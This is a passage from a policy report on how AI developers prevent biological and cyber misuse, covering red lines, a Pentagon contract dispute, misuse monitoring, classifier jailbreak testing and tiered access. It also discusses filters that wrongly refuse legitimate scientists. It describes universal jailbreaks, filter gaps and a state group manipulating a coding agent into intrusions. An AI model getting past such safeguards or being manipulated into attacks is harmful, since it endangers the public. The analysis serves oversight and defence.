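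The rule doesn't settle every case. Scientists sometimes make an agent more dangerous in order to learn how to defend against it, and a change can have effects that nobody predicted. Someone must check the laboratory and grant an exemption before such work begins. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program through which researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards, but its policy doesn't make clear whether acceptance also lifts the prohibition. Anthropic is clearer on cybersecurity, where it states that the ban doesn't apply to work that a system's owner has authorised.

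#### The novelist

A novelist who wants a convincing outbreak is not developing a weapon, so a rule about uses alone would allow her to ask for a working method. But the method would be just as dangerous in a novel, and anyone could claim to be writing one. A rule about behaviour prohibits the model from giving the method for any purpose. The model can still help with the characters, the investigation and the panic while keeping the science vague, which does the book little harm. If she asks for more, the model refuses. She keeps her account unless the pattern of her requests stops looking like research for a novel.

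Anthropic's child safety clauses mention fictional settings, but its weapons clauses don't. Adding the same words to the weapons clauses would let a reviewer apply them without deciding whether a user who claims to be writing a novel really is.

#### The state laboratory

A government laboratory might be developing a treatment, a detector or a weapon, and much of the early work could look the same in all three cases. The laboratory may also have legal authority that an ordinary company lacks. OpenAI requires prior approval for national security uses and can grant exceptions limited to a specific partner, use and set of conditions. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

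If the ban on biological weapons is a red line, no contract can permit work on such weapons, whatever the customer's authority. A contract could permit protective research, but it is hard to decide who should certify that the research is protective. A software company is badly placed to inspect a government's laboratories, and a laboratory shouldn't certify itself. The OECD essay's behavioural rule applies to help for "an unauthorised user", but the essay does not specify who authorises users. The most workable arrangement is probably for a separate public body, such as the laboratory's licensing body, to vouch for a named project in writing. That body would belong to the same government, so the arrangement offers little protection against a state that has decided to build a weapon.

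### Concrete lines and abstract ones

Making a rule precise has a drawback, and the clearest account of it comes from a related subject. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do the work of AI researchers. The interviews did not concern weapons, and the paper defines a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments", which is closer to a capability threshold than to a ban.

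The researchers were divided over whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. A forecaster told the interviewers that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. A score on a particular test is easy to check but may have little to do with what people fear. "Autonomous self-improvement" is much closer to that fear, but it is hard to measure, and some definitions might include ordinary software that optimises code. Others worried that a line set too early would block useful work and that one set too late would be useless.

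These interviews are better evidence of what experts argue than of how many hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, the sample was not random, and Field and colleagues used an AI model to help classify the participants' positions.

The same dilemma arises with biological weapons. A developer could prohibit detailed help with a fixed list of agents. Reviewers could apply that rule easily, but an attacker could choose an agent that isn't on the list, and doctors who treat the listed diseases would meet constant refusals. The rule "No substantial help with a biological weapon" captures the danger much better, but two conscientious reviewers might apply it in opposite ways.

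One reply, from the OECD essay, is to describe what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, and then narrow the grey area between them case by case. The vaccine researcher and the novelist fall in that grey area. The method works only if somebody keeps adding cases, because new models and new science will lead to requests that nobody considered.

A prohibition works better still if the abstract rule stays in force alongside the list of concrete ones. A request for detailed help with a listed agent then counts as a breach unless the user can show otherwise, and the general rule covers whatever the list leaves out. Anthropic's policy already combines broad bans with specific prohibited acts in roughly this way. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A list is trustworthy in this sense because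 a persuasive user or a hurried manager will find it hard to argue with.

IDAIS and the OECD essay would also put the burden on developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the line, so a regulator would not have to catch every breach. But the essay concedes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot demonstrate this, since people keep finding ways past the models' refusals. It says those developers must then go back and build something else. A regulator that took this literally would have to keep most of today's leading models off the market. Otherwise, it would end up accepting the best available evidence, which again raises the problem of who judges that evidence.

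Some participants in Field and colleagues' study preferred transparency to fixed limits. They wanted developers to report their progress so that governments could respond as events unfolded. This suits a gradual change such as the automation of research, but it works less well for weapons, because a report that a model has helped someone start an epidemic comes too late to be of much use.

*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (Lee, 2026) tries to avoid the dilemma by setting limits on how a model ranks values, such as security or power, instead of on what it does in particular cases. Lee tested seven models with about 397,000 forced choices. The rankings are easy to measure, but Lee has not yet shown that they predict how models behave. Even if they do, they would reveal little about whether a model with good values can be tricked into explaining something dangerous.

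The dilemma is less severe for biological weapons than for automated research. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to build a biological weapon, so people disagree about which requests amount to helping with one. With automated research, they disagree about whether the research itself is bad. This is a good reason to write a red line for biological weapons now, but to be more cautious about generalising from it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for an international agreement, would cover a wider range of uses and behaviours (see the section on agreements between states).

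### When a customer rejects the limits

A developer's usage policy is a term of a contract, and a powerful customer can refuse to accept it. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, refused to accept Anthropic's. The dispute tested whether a developer can hold a government to limits the government does not want, though it did not concern biological weapons.

The two sides' accounts differ on some points. The department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic says this began in March 2025, under a government-specific usage policy. The company later stated in a court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that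 the department insisted in September 2025 on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic claims that it then dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" a demand for unrestricted access. He accepted that the military should make operational decisions but argued that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He also thought today's systems were too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

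On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic presented a supply-chain risk to national security. The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude on work for the department. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the department used a rarely invoked law when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

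The department issued designations under two laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March. In August she held that the department had violated the company's right to free speech, and she struck down one designation. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but decided that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the department had good reason to worry that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse military work that the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract.

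Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law to mean that a supplier that openly and honestly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk that lets the government blacklist it (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

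The majority's evidence against Anthropic included the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Training a model to refuse is the one form of prohibition that doesn't depend on the customer's cooperation. If the ruling stands, a company that trains its model to refuse certain military tasks takes a risk that a company relying on contract wording may avoid. The department has a serious argument that a military can't plan around a tool that might decline an order for reasons its manufacturer chose. Henderson's answer seems stronger where the manufacturer has disclosed those reasons in advance, because the customer can then buy something else.

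The department did reach an agreement with OpenAI, which announced the contract in late February and named three red lines, including "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes the weapons limit as applying where law or policy requires human control. The department could presumably loosen such a limit by changing its policy. In July, OpenAI published principles that made the ban conditional, ruling out decisions over the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof that the contract enforces the limits OpenAI claims for it.

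Terms that allow "all lawful uses" rule out biological weapons, because US law and an international treaty already prohibit them. A developer could accept that wording and formally give up little, but the government laboratory's own lawyers, not the developer, would then decide what counts as protective research.

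## Monitoring how a model is used

A developer cannot enforce a prohibition against users whose misuse it never notices. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short account of the team that looks for misuse of Claude, lists the steps of monitoring as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Leads come from automated tools, Anthropic's enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources.

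### From a flagged request to a ban

The stages work from different information, so a later stage may catch a user whom an earlier one missed.

| Stage | What it works from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier during the conversation | The current question and answer | Who is asking, and what they have asked elsewhere |
| Later analysis of stored conversations | Whole conversations, with time to run a slower and better model | Anything the developer did not keep |
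| Linking of accounts | Shared networks, payment details and sign-up patterns | People who leave no common trace |
| Human investigation | All of the above, plus outside knowledge, such as what an institution does | Most conversations, because reviewers are few |
| Ban | The investigators' findings | Users who return under another name or switch to another company's model |
| Warning to authorities or other companies | The investigators' findings | Cases in which the recipient cannot act or chooses not to |

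Only the classifier can stop an answer before the user has it. Anthropic's classifiers score the text as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. They have to use little enough compute to run on every conversation and be fast enough not to keep people waiting, which limits how good they can be.

Later analysis has neither limit, but it happens after the user has the answer. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized" this stage in its defences against chemical and biological weapons because the results had not been actionable enough. Its later description of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 still lists this analysis, also called offline monitoring, among the layers in use.

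Linking accounts matters because users can spread a project over many conversations that each look ordinary. Conversely, a single account can carry requests from many users. Anthropic investigated one account in 2026 that belonged to a reseller who was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. The account's history mixed together the activity of different people, and banning it would cut off every customer, regardless of what each was doing.

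Some warnings are much more useful than others. Deputies could act on the Florida user's alleged threat because it named a target. A warning that a foreign virologist's project might have a second purpose gives the recipient much less to act on.

### How well the filters work

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. Its engineers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits college chemistry homework, for instance, but forbids help with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. The engineers use a model to generate example conversations from the list, then train the classifier on those examples. If the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

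In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to try to defeat a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards that works on nearly every question in a dangerous field. A trick that works once is much less useful to a novice, who would need dependable answers to a long series of questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, by the researchers' estimate, but nobody submitted a method that got the model to answer all ten test questions, even in half the detail an unprotected model would give.

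The classifiers reduced the success rate of the testers' prompts far more than the model's refusal training did. On a sample of those prompts, refusal training reduced the rate only from about 16% to 14%. With classifiers on both questions and answers, it fell to 0.5%.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold a product with it. Sharma and colleagues then built a more permissive version, which refused over 95% of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 of them. The two best-known results therefore come from different systems, because the human testers attacked the prototype and did not specifically attack the version with the low refusal rate.

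*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A "probe" that needs very little computation screens every exchange by reading numbers the main model already computes as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more computation and considers the question and answer together. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%.

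| | First generation (Sharma and colleagues) | Successor (Cunningham and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of traffic |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Human testing | More than 3,000 hours, on the stricter prototype | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks found in that testing | None | None |

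The first generation lost its clean record in further tests, when Cunningham and colleagues found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on one system. Four of them drew answers to every test question, with half the normal detail. Similar tests on the successor found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and it did not work on every question. If the successor were no better, about 3.7 serious weaknesses would be expected in that many attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The successor is probably harder to defeat, but one weakness is too few to be sure, and the bounty rules and questions also changed between the tests.

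The fall in refusals is also smaller than the 87% Anthropic advertises, which is a drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own first-generation system, which makes the drop about a third, and two intermediate designs refused even less often than the successor. The clearest gain is in efficiency, since the successor needs only 3.5% of the first generation's extra computing. The 0.05% figure doesn't carry over to newer models. It comes from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and Anthropic has since given Claude Fable 5 a wider safety margin, which blocks more harmless requests in return for more assurance.

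Testers have defeated filters in use. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks its testers had found, though the repairs took longer than it had hoped. It knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak. By then it was offering up to $45,000 for a new one, and more than 100 people a month were trying to find one. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, using automated tools and substantial effort. A well-funded attacker could make a similar effort and would not report the result.

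Filters can also fail to prevent misuse because they are not switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in filtering on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to the technology blog rud.is (2026), the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but conceded that it now seemed more likely that other such gaps existed. No test of a classifier's accuracy would have revealed the problem. Sharma and colleagues had found a smaller problem of this kind in 2025, when an apparent jailbreak turned out to be an engineering error in how the filter was connected.

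### Ten conversations in 100 million

In the first section's example, ten requests in about a million were malicious, and most of the filter's alarms were false. Dangerous conversations may be much rarer. Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a model every day, and ten of them are dangerous. A first filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 9.5 dangerous conversations on an average day, along with about 100,000 innocent ones.

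Suppose a second filter checks every conversation the first one flagged. It catches 90% of the dangerous conversations it checks and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. All these figures are invented.

| | Dangerous | Innocent | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 99,999,990 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the first filter | 9.5 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 10,500 |
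| Flagged by both filters | 8.55 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 118 |

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flagged conversation, the first filter alone would require about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts. Adding the second filter would reduce that to 21 people but miss almost one more conversation a day. Together the two filters miss 1.45 of the ten each day, or about 530 a year.

The 1% false-alarm rate assumed for the second filter is optimistic, because the innocent conversations that reach it already looked dangerous to the first filter. A vaccine researcher's questions about a virus are an example. If the second filter wrongly flags 10% of these conversations, it produces 10,000 false alarms a day and the company needs about 210 reviewers. A second filter therefore helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and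 a separate classifier agreed less often than two separate classifiers did, and that pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers.

How much traffic a filter should flag also depends on what happens to the flagged conversations. Anthropic's probe can flag 5.5% of traffic, which would be 5.5 million conversations a day in this example, because another piece of software checks them next. A developer that sent flagged conversations to human reviewers, or refused every flagged request, would have to set the probe to flag far less.

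Attackers who need many conversations are easier to catch, at least in principle. Anthropic expects a novice's weapons project to take dozens of queries over weeks or months. A filter that catches one dangerous conversation in five would have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten, if its chance of catching each one were independent. But a method that gets one question past a filter will probably get the next one past it too, which is why developers pay much more for universal jailbreaks than for others.

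### Five biological cases

The five biological cases mentioned earlier come from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so the number of cases doesn't show how common misuse is. Only one case, which concerned distillation, involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models at the time.

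| Case | The work | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists | A grant application for research on altering chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread | Blocked every exchange about the application |
| A bird flu researcher | Planning, data analysis and editing for a study of how the virus adapts to mammals | Confined the researcher to older, weaker models |
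| A customer of a reseller | A complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Let it through, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| A venom researcher | A library of venom molecules and software to optimise them, with painkillers as one goal | Mostly let it through |
| A toxin researcher | Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Mostly let it through |

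In the chikungunya case, the classifier worked as intended, and the investigation could have ended there. Reviewers continued because the application appeared to come from civilian scientists but listed a military institute as the site of the work. That led them to the platform, which was serving scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told other AI companies and governments, but the operator regained access within days.

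The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judges that the help was largely clerical, because the filters on its better models had left the researcher with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. A filter that doesn't stop a project can therefore still be useful, because it reduces the quality of the help.

The filters let the venom and toxin work through because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons. The users in these cases were trained scientists working on new molecules that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concedes that in such technical fields "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user", and concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted (see the next section).

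Anthropic's evidence does not show that any of the five scientists was building a weapon. The company treats their efforts to hide as a warning sign, but hiding a location is weak evidence of a hostile purpose, because anyone in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to do it to use Claude at all. The toxin researcher also told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports, which is stronger evidence but could still be ordinary caution about unpublished work.

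In the venom and toxin cases, the stated reason for the bans was that the users had evaded the regional restrictions. A scientist doing the same work from a permitted country might have kept the account. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Cyberattacks and distillation

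Cyberattacks leave more evidence for a monitor to examine, because the model often carries out part of the attack and leaves a record of the commands. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 6.5% had used it to move through a network they had already entered.

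Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, as Anthropic suggests, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding the dangerous ones. The sample can't separate these explanations because it contains only accounts that Anthropic had caught, through automated safeguards or investigation, and for which it had enough detail to assess the attackers' methods.

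Some of the usual signs of a skilled attacker are no longer reliable. The least skilled users in the study averaged about 16 distinct techniques and the most skilled about 20, because the model supplies much of the skill. Anthropic found that the best remaining sign was how far the attacker had automated the operation, using software that let the model move from one stage to the next without human involvement.

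In November 2025, Anthropic documented an espionage campaign in which a group it suspects of working for a state manipulated Claude Code, a programming tool, into trying to break into targets around the world. The model ran commands, stole passwords and made tactical decisions, and people stepped in at only a few points. The campaign used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk users, but its score on Anthropic's own risk scale, which accounts for automation, was 100, the maximum. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

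Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, is even harder to detect from the content of individual conversations. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to copy Claude's reasoning. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The requests covered subjects such as software engineering, which a weapons filter is not designed to flag. Yet Anthropic says its research shows that a model trained on such answers can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers hardly mention those subjects, and that the model does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Developers have to detect this misuse from the volume of traffic and the links between accounts.

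OpenAI and Google have published comparable accounts of distillation. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has drawn attention to the practice since early 2025, and Google released a threat tracker on it in 2026. But as far as Anthropic knows, no other private company had published evidence that people might be using its products to develop biological weapons.

### What outsiders can check

After the September report, The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that Anthropic publishes "stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it uncritically. The complaint is correct for the biological cases, although one anonymous post is a weak source. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. That is a good reason, but without the names nobody can ask the scientists for their side or have another virologist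 read the grant applications.

The cyber cases are easier to check because Anthropic published technical traces of several operations, such as internet addresses, which other companies can look for in their own records. In July 2026 Microsoft separately described a method of attack through hotel networks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. Microsoft's description supports part of Anthropic's account, but it doesn't confirm what the group did with Claude.

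Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusions, because it wants to sell its strongest biological models only to approved customers and the five cases support that policy. But it also volunteered several embarrassing facts, including the operator's return within days, and these admissions deserve less suspicion than its claims of success.

Even an honest company's report will omit failures the company has not noticed. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the contractor platforms were running without biological filters, and it has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. An external evaluator could reduce reliance on the company's word by confidentially reading a random sample of closed investigations and a sample of traffic that nobody flagged.

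### Privacy

Most monitoring after the first filter depends on a record of what people wrote. Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts. According to the security company Security Arsenal, Anthropic keeps these customers' prompts and answers only as long as it needs to serve the request. Real-time classifiers can still run, but investigators have nothing to read afterwards. The chikungunya platform used such a service, and its customers continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for safe access to its strongest biological capabilities.

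Customers have good reasons to object to monitoring. A hospital or law firm may be unable to use a service that stores what its staff type, and any store of conversations is a target for thieves. Monitoring can also expose information about people who never dealt with the developer. Anthropic found that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had been secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude. While investigating, it came across working passwords, internal company documents and police surveillance tools belonging to people who probably did not know their requests were going to Anthropic.

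How long a developer keeps conversations determines how much of a long project an investigator can reconstruct. If the developer in the earlier example kept everything for 30 days, it would hold three billion conversations at any time, about 300 of them dangerous, and could see only the last month of a project that might take many months. If it instead deleted unflagged conversations at once and kept those flagged by the first filter for a year, it would hold 36.5 million conversations, about 1% as many, including 95% of the year's dangerous ones. But it would lose the ordinary-looking conversations around them, which may contain the evidence needed to clear an innocent scientist or expose a careful attacker.

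Another option is to analyse conversations without showing them to anyone. Software can summarise each one, remove identifying details and show analysts only topics that many people have raised. This can reveal a new kind of fraud, but it works badly for catastrophic misuse, because hiding small groups to protect privacy will also hide ten dangerous conversations among 100 million. To find those, somebody eventually has to read what a particular person wrote.

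The same tools could be used for surveillance. Anthropic's 30-day search started from users' links to state institutions rather than from suspicious requests, and most of what it found was innocent. Anthropic says that AI companies can see threats that governments can't, and presents this as an opportunity for policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. A government might ask the company to look for dissidents or journalists. The developer can reduce this risk by limiting searches to a few catastrophic harms, requiring a recorded reason before anyone opens a conversation, and letting an outside body inspect those records. These safeguards would not help much against a government that could compel the company to search for something else.

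### Judging a monitor

Four measures show whether monitoring works: the share of dangerous use it catches, the number of false alarms, the time it takes to ban someone, and how often banned users return.

The catch rate is the hardest to know, because a developer can't count the users it missed. To estimate it, the developer can hire testers to pose as attackers, much as the US Government Accountability Office did in its covert trials. It can also compare two independent sources of leads. Suppose its own tools find 60 dangerous accounts, outside partners report 20, and 15 are on both lists. The tools found 15 of the partners' 20, or 75%. If they also found 75% of all dangerous accounts, there are about 80 in total. If both sources overlook the same careful people, the true number is higher.

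An average false alarm rate can hide a serious burden on a few users. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned advanced biology and all the wrongful refusals fell on those conversations, an overall wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that half of them were refused. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic. Developers should therefore publish the rate for each scientific field as well as the average.

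Time to ban should be measured from the first prohibited request, not from when someone noticed it. In one of the cyber cases, an attacker used a stolen access key to Claude for about three weeks. Three weeks is a long time for a data thief, but it might still be early in a weapons project that takes months. Sometimes the misuse is finished before any ban could take effect. Claude drafted the whole poxvirus grant application in about an hour, so only a classifier could have stopped it.

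The number of bans is a poor measure of whether banned users stay out. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that 1.45 million accounts were banned in the second half of 2025, for violations of every kind, but one persistent operator can account for thousands of bans. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. It would be more informative to publish the share of banned users who return, but a developer can count only those it recognises, so the rate would fall if it got worse at recognising them. Testers could measure the rate more reliably by getting themselves banned, with the developer's consent, and then trying to open new accounts.

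## Deciding who may use which capabilities

A developer that vets users, as Anthropic does for its strongest biological capabilities, can set access levels separately for each subject. A company approved to test networks might get more help with hacking but still get the same refusals as other users when it asks about biological viruses.

### From internal use to public weights

A developer gives up some control each time it widens access to a model.

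| Release | What the developer can monitor | What it can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Everything, if it records what its own staff do | Everything, at once |
| A few vetted partners | Most use, unless a contract limits the records | Each partner's safeguards and access |
| Verified professionals | Each account's use, linked to a confirmed identity | One user's permissions, or the whole programme |
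| The public, with safeguards | Each account's use, often without a confirmed identity | Filters for everyone, single accounts, or the model itself |
| Public weights | Almost nothing | Only future versions |

Dishonest employees and thieves can still misuse a model that is kept internal (see the section on protecting the model). The last step in the table, releasing the weights, gives up the most control. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, then interrupted access and announced in its *Newsroom* that the model would return globally on 1 July. It could interrupt and restore the service because customers had never held the weights. Withdrawing a model still can't take back answers that users have already received.

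A developer can also share a model's results without giving customers direct access to the model. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, runs on Claude Mythos. Claude Enterprise customers can use Claude Security without joining the verification programme for security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A customer who can only request a scan has far fewer ways to misuse the model than one who can give it instructions, although a list of flaws in somebody else's code would still help an attacker.

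### Fable and Mythos: one model, two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both models. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

When Fable's classifiers flag a high-risk request, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* names Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The user still gets help, which is less frustrating than a refusal, but not from the strongest model. The bird flu researcher in the previous section was in a similar position.

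In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it passes requests to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, to an Opus model. It is sensible to separate finding flaws from exploiting them, because a program's owner can often repair a flaw without writing an exploit for it. The restriction still makes defenders' work harder, because large organisations have more flaws than they can fix at once, and a working exploit shows which ones are urgent.

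The boundary is stricter in biology. Fable answers medical and elementary questions, and Anthropic reports that its latest filters interrupt harmless requests of this kind 85% less often than the filters it launched with Fable 5. But questions about research and development in the life sciences still go to the Opus models. Working biologists therefore gain little from the new filters unless Anthropic admits them to its Life Sciences Verification Program, which had only just enrolled its first participants in September.

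Access to this class of model widened quickly during 2026.

| Date | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|
| April | A handful of organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing |
| June | About 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, and the public through Fable 5 |
| September | A set of US organisations for Mythos 5.1, and the public through Fable 5.1 |
| October | Security professionals who pass verification, including individuals on paid plans |
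| November | The same groups for version 5.2, with fewer blocked requests in Fable |

In April, Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a general release. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic says it had improved the safeguards in the meantime, and more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). That is useful evidence, but the first prototype of Anthropic's filters was tested for longer, at 3,000 hours, and later versions turned out to have serious weaknesses.

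The filters have also become less obtrusive. Anthropic said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber filters on Fable 5.1 than from the earlier ones, and Help Net Security reports another 60% fall in cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2. Both reductions came within about two months, but they can't be combined into one figure because the second also covers other products. Part of the first reduction came from Anthropic's decision to permit searches for vulnerabilities. A fall in blocks can therefore mean that a filter has become more accurate or that its developer has become more permissive, and developers should report the two effects separately.

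Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, only the software that recognises the account and applies the right filters separates them. The contractor platforms that ran without biological filters for eleven months show how this separation can fail. Developers should test it by trying to reach the restricted capabilities from an ordinary account, as well as by trying to fool the classifier.

### Astra: a small group first

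OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened the safeguards that the model's Critical rating required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a staged release in which a small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity capabilities first, followed by approved defenders through Daybreak Blue, a tier of the company's cybersecurity programme. Everyone else would get Astra with those capabilities restricted.

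Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and people responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Withholding their names may protect the testers from attackers seeking access to the model, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether OpenAI chose well. Fortune also reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so OpenAI both decides which defenders to trust and earns money from approving them.

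Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. That is why OpenAI supplements trained refusals with classifiers and later analysis of conversations. It also makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high risk than from the general public.

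The name of a tier says little about what it unlocks. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attack techniques, and Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* gives the results:

| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
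| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, approval for Daybreak Blue opened up only 2% of requests for this kind of work, so the important decision was whom to admit to Daybreak Red, the tier for specialised work such as exploit development. Blue may matter much more with Astra. In OpenAI's published tests using Blue-level access, Astra built working exploits and got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws. If Blue customers get the same abilities, OpenAI has good reason to check those customers more carefully than it did with Sol.

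OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run, and warned that they might block legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. Starting too strict is better than starting too lenient when a developer can loosen the filters later.

### What a verifier can check

To vet a user, a developer has to establish who they are, whether they belong to the institution they name, and what they intend to do. Identity is the easiest to check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes how an outside company, Persona, examines a government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

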